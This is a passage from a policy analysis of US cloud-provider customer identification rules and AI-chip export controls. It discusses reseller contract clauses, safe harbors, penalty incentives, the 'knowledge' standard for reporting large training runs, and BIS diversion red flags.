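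The case also shows what help an American company can expect from a foreign regulator. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying, "We do not enforce America's export controls". He added that Singapore facilitates American checks and investigates possible breaches of its own laws, and that its investigation of Megaspeed was continuing. This helps once suspicions arise, but it isn't the regular supervision that banks depend on.

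### A checklist for a reliance clause

A provider that relies on a reseller's checks needs more in the contract than a promise to follow the law.

| Subject | What the clause should require |
|---|---|
| Scope | The checks the reseller will do and the customers they cover. The reseller must either forbid further resale or impose the same terms on the next reseller. |
| Evidence | A file on each customer, with the documents the reseller relied on. For large customers, the file also names the ultimate parent and says whether the customer resells. The reseller hands over any file within five days. |
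| Audit | A yearly review by an independent auditor with no stake in the business. The auditor starts from the provider's list of running machines, samples ordinary customers and examines every large one. |
| Notice | A report within five days of learning about a large training run, a large customer's new parent company, an official investigation or a blacklisting. |
| Liability | Compensation for losses caused by false information, backed by a deposit or insurance. The provider may suspend a suspicious customer at once and the whole reseller if it doesn't correct a serious fault. |

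Five days is a suggestion, but the reseller's deadline has to be much shorter than the provider's own. If Commerce gives a provider ten days to produce a document and the contract gives the reseller ten days to send it, the provider has no time to read it.

The liability clause can only divide the loss between the two companies, not release the provider from a government penalty. The deposit is needed because a reseller with no assets can't pay compensation. It could be small for most resellers and larger for those that sell many AI chips.

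A reseller with 50 customers who run ordinary websites doesn't need a yearly audit. The provider could examine ten of the reseller's files for $390 and spend the rest of its effort on resellers whose customers rent hundreds of chips. The provider's right to suspend a single customer is worth keeping in even the simplest contract, because it lets the provider act on a suspicion without cutting off the other 49.

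## Safe harbors for providers that follow set steps in good faith

A provider that checks its customers carefully will still let some impostors through, and it needs to know beforehand whether the government will fine it when that happens. The 2024 cloud proposal doesn't make this clear. It calls for a "risk-based" customer identification program (CIP), which the Department of Commerce defines as one based on an "appropriate assessment of the relevant risks". Those risks depend on what the provider sells, how people open accounts and who its customers are.

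The proposal also requires every CIP to include certain elements, such as procedures for verifying foreign customers and keeping records. A provider that includes them all may still break the rule, because its program must also be "appropriate" for its size, products and risks. Under a safe harbor, a provider that took every listed step would be safe from penalties, and one that preferred other methods could use them at its own risk.

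The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects that Commerce names the risks but gives providers no way to decide which steps those risks require. If Commerce inspects a provider's customer identification program and finds a fault, it tells the provider what is wrong and allows a reasonable time to fix it. But the proposal doesn't rule out a fine for the period before the repair. The provider must also certify every year that its program meets the standards, and a false or misleading certification is a separate violation. Adding a sentence to protect any provider that fixes an honest fault on time would remove much of the worry with almost no loss of security.

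Commerce also asked the public whether it should receive and approve every CIP. Approval would give a provider the most certainty, but it would be slow. If approving a program took the 20 staff hours that Commerce allowed for reviewing one notification, approving programs for all 1,837 firms in its high estimate would take about 18 people working full time for a year.

### How penalties lead to too much checking

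The civil penalties described earlier can reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a provider contested a proposed fine, Commerce would have 30 days to decide. Anyone who knowingly lies to the government could also face up to five years in prison under a separate law.

Commerce doesn't specify whether a poor program counts as one violation or as one for each badly checked customer. If each customer counted separately, ten badly checked customers could cost the server host $2.5 million, more than its yearly revenue.

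Suppose that an extra check costs c, the fine is P, and the check lowers the chance of a fine by r. The check is worth buying if

c < r × P

A $39 check saves a provider money on average if it reduces the chance of a $250,000 fine by more than about 1 in 6,400. Commerce would rarely impose that maximum, but even with a $10,000 fine the threshold is about 1 in 256. A provider that can't tell where its duty ends will therefore keep adding checks. With a clear stopping point, checks beyond it would not reduce the chance of a fine.

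This caution could be expensive for the server host. If it gave all 14,000 of its American customers the full $39 check instead of the two-minute check assumed earlier, the cost would rise from $55,000 to $546,000, an increase equal to about a fifth of its revenue.

Some small firms would do the opposite. The owners of a nearly bankrupt host can't lose much more than the company, so a larger fine won't make them more careful, and they may skip the checks and hope nobody inspects them. The coalition expects this kind of split, with well-funded providers doing more than the rule requires and small ones facing constant legal uncertainty.

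### What counts as knowledge

A provider must report a foreign customer's large AI training run only if it has "knowledge" of the run. As in the export rules, knowledge includes awareness that a run is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if the provider consciously disregards facts it knows or willfully avoids learning the facts.

Under this definition, carelessness alone shouldn't count as knowledge, because a provider that never thought about a customer's purpose isn't aware of any probability. But when Commerce explains the penalties, it says a provider must report a transaction that it knows "or should know" about, which could cover a careless provider. A final rule should use only one of these tests.

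Suppose a foreign company rents 5,000 H100 chips from an American cloud provider for three months and doesn't explain why. At $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $22 million, and the maximum civil penalty for a missing report could reach twice that, or $44 million.

The duty covers any transaction that "could result" in the training of a covered model, so it applies if the provider knows the deal could lead to training, even if it doesn't know that training is under way. The rental comes to 10.9 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations at realistic speeds and 7.8 × 10^25 at the chips' 8-bit peak. If Commerce set the trigger at 10^26, the provider could rule out a reportable run from its invoices. If the trigger were 10^25, whether the provider had to report would depend on what else it had learned.

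| What else happens | Does the provider have knowledge? |
|---|---|
| The customer is a film studio and says it is rendering a film | Probably not |
| The customer wants all 5,000 chips on one very fast network and won't give a reason | Probably |
| The customer's engineers ask how to resume an interrupted training run on all the chips | Almost certainly |
| A salesperson wants to ask about the purpose, and a manager forbids it | Probably, because the manager avoided the answer |
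| After a month, the customer announces that it is training its largest model yet | Yes, and the 15 days for a report begin |

These answers are judgments, since Commerce has never enforced the rule, but they are consistent with its own examples. In one, a deal is reportable because an American company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. In another, a training project that starts out too modest to report becomes reportable when new results suggest the model will be more capable than planned.

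The coalition replies that providers can't see what customers run and don't employ people who could judge an AI model. Yet each provider would have to describe, on the yearly certification form, the tools it uses to detect large training runs, and many hosts would have to answer that they have none.

The 2026 remote-access rule also depends on knowledge, but of a different fact. The 5,000 chips have about 79 million TPP, more than six times the trigger, so the operator mainly needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The customer's purpose matters only if it is running an exempt recommender system. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule tests what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction, so a dated record of the questions and answers is worth keeping.

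### Lists of adequate steps

The coalition asked Commerce to define several safe harbors for providers whose terms let them suspend customers for illegal use. The carve-outs discussed earlier include its proposals for mass-market products and for customers who appear American. Two other proposals concern foreign customers of business products.

For a foreign individual, the provider could accept the person's own statement of identity unless it had specific reasons to think the statement false. For a foreign company, the provider would satisfy the duty to identify the owners by asking in good faith who they are, even if only by email, at least twice during and after sign-up and then once a year.

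Neither proposal does well against customers who hide their identity. A hacker could give a false name, such as Anna Schmidt of Berlin, and the provider would record it and open the account. A front company could ignore both emails and keep its servers. The provider would be protected from liability in both cases, but an investigator would find only a false name for the hacker and no record of who owns the front company.

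The coalition cites a federal rule on television captions as a precedent. Companies that distribute programs may rely on a producer's certificate that the captions comply, and they aren't responsible for a false certificate unless they knew or should have known it was false. That condition is stricter than the "specific reasons" standard the coalition proposes for itself. The comparison is also weak because any viewer can notice missing captions, while nobody outside the provider can see that Anna Schmidt doesn't exist.

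A better list would include at least one fact that the customer can't make up. For an individual, the provider could compare the stated country with the card's issuing country and send a code to the telephone number. For a company, it could check the business register and refuse large amounts of compute until it knows who the owners are. Commerce asked whether to refer to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, which would be a sensible starting point for the technical details.

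### Taking a customer's word about its AI model

The coalition also wants to let providers rely on a customer's certificate about whether its model is large enough to report. The case for this is stronger than the case for accepting a statement of identity, because the customer knows the answer. An honest foreign developer also has little reason to hide it, since the provider would file a report rather than refuse service. Under the 2026 remote-access rule, a customer has a much stronger reason to lie, because it might lose its chips if it tells the truth.

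If the company with 5,000 chips falsely certified that it was forecasting the weather, the provider would file no report and the government would learn nothing. The provider might not have known the chips' real use without the certificate either, but with it there is at least a signed false statement. The 2024 cloud proposal forbids false statements to Commerce made "indirectly through any other person", which might cover a customer whose certificate the provider passes on. A fine could be hard to collect from a company abroad, but losing access to American clouds would hurt its business.

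The coalition attached no conditions to this safe harbor, which is a serious gap. The certificate should include numbers the provider can compare with its invoices. If the customer certified that its only workload was a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations but used all 10.9 million chip-hours, the chips would have averaged about 13 percent of their 16-bit peak. A provider should ask about such low use before accepting the certificate again.

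Each safe harbor needs a limit, so that it protects a deceived provider and not a willing one.

| Safe harbor | What a liar could do | What should end the provider's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an individual's statement | Invent a name | Ignoring a card or telephone number that belongs to someone else |
| Asking a company twice for its owners | Leave both emails unanswered | Renting it many chips despite its silence |
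| Accepting a certificate about an AI model | Deny the training or understate its size | Ignoring invoices, support requests or public statements that contradict it |

A provider should also lose its protection if its staff suggested the false answer or had orders not to look for contradictions.

### The May 2025 guidance on chips and cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already published steps for preventing a related problem, the illegal diversion of advanced chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 new red flags.

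| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Buying history | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or has received far more since |
| Identity and address | The company has almost no online presence or a website whose language versions differ suspiciously. Its address is a home, a virtual office, near a blacklisted company or in a country that needs a license |
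| Delivery and ownership | The installation address is unknown, the recipient is a business such as a mail center, or the seller can't find out where the parent company has its headquarters |
| Data center | The site can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space, or a cloud provider can't confirm that none of its users have their headquarters in China |

BIS also lists seven steps for sellers dealing with new customers and cloud providers. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. They should also warn the customer about the license rules and get a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. The data center should attest in writing that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers, and BIS recommends confirming this with a visit or an independent auditor. Sellers should look more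 closely at any data center that can run more than 10 megawatts of these servers, or roughly 7,100 H100s.

Many honest companies would trigger a red flag. A cloud company founded in 2023 can't have bought chips before October 2022. A provider with one small Chinese customer can't confirm that it has no Chinese customers, even though the 2026 remote-access rule allows it to rent that customer a modest number of chips. The flags therefore justify asking questions but are poor grounds for refusing a sale. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* advises companies to investigate and resolve a red flag before going ahead.

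BIS doesn't promise that a company which takes all seven steps in the guidance will escape a penalty, and it warns that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement. A company with good records can argue that it looked for the facts, which should help if officials accuse it of willful avoidance. But the records can also hurt the company if they show that it noticed a red flag and shipped anyway.

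The same document includes a policy statement about "catch-all" controls, which can require a license for an otherwise permitted item because of how it will be used. A seller may need a license if it knows that a cloud provider will use chips to train AI for a company based in China, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that BIS mentions non-US cloud providers, whereas its earlier guidance mentioned only American ones. BIS also warns that it may blacklist foreign companies that train such models even if they haven't broken any rule, and a safe harbor from fines wouldn't prevent this.

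Published guidance can even give companies knowledge of a problem. On the same day, BIS announced a high probability that certain Chinese-made AI chips had needed a US license during design or production. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring BIS's own knowledge on the industry. A company that uses one of those chips after the announcement can hardly claim that it was unaware of this.

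Lawyers mostly read the documents as preparation for enforcement. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025), the law firm Hughes Hubbard expects cases based on awareness of a high probability, and admits that companies will have to make "inherently subjective judgments" about how much to investigate. Gibson Dunn, another law firm, concluded that BIS now expects more diligence from both cloud providers and their chip suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025). These firms sell compliance advice, but the wording of the guidance supports their reading. It doesn't promise protection to companies that follow the list, and ignoring the list makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance.

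### A fixed checklist or a general standard

| | Fixed checklist | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High, if the provider records each step | Low, until officials have decided some cases |
| Cost to a small firm | Low, if the list is short and suits its business | High, because it needs legal advice to know when to stop |
| Ease of gaming | High, because criminals can read the list | Lower, because providers check different things |

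A general standard burdens small firms most. If a lawyer needs 40 hours to judge whether a program is adequate, the opinion costs $6,280 at Commerce's rate. That is 0.3 percent of the server host's revenue, but 2.6 percent for a host a tenth of its size, and the lawyer may still be unsure. A very large cloud provider has lawyers on staff and can tolerate some vagueness. It might even prefer a general standard, because a rigid list could force it to replace its own methods with worse ones.

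The main weakness of a checklist is that people can game it. A forger who learns to pass the checks at one host can pass them at every host that uses the same list. A provider that is certain of its protection also has little reason to investigate when something seems odd. Gaming would matter most for cheap servers, because hackers can keep opening accounts until one works. A company seeking 5,000 chips gets fewer attempts and attracts more attention.

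An optional checklist with an exception for ignored warning signs seems the best compromise. The exception needs careful wording, because a broad one would bring back the uncertainty the checklist was meant to remove. A "should have known" test would make it easy for officials to decide after an attack that the signs were obvious. A fairer rule would remove protection only when the provider had contradictory facts in its own records and failed to follow them up within a set number of days. Very large rentals could justify the stricter "should have known" test, since a provider earning $22 million from one customer can afford more checks.

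Commerce would also have to keep the list current. It could publish a dated version each year and judge providers by the version in force when they made the check. A provider that followed the 2027 list then wouldn't be fined because forgers learned to beat it in 2028. Operators covered by the 2026 remote-access rule could ask for a similar list before comments close on January 19, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of that rule calls for "robust due diligence" but doesn't list steps that would satisfy it.
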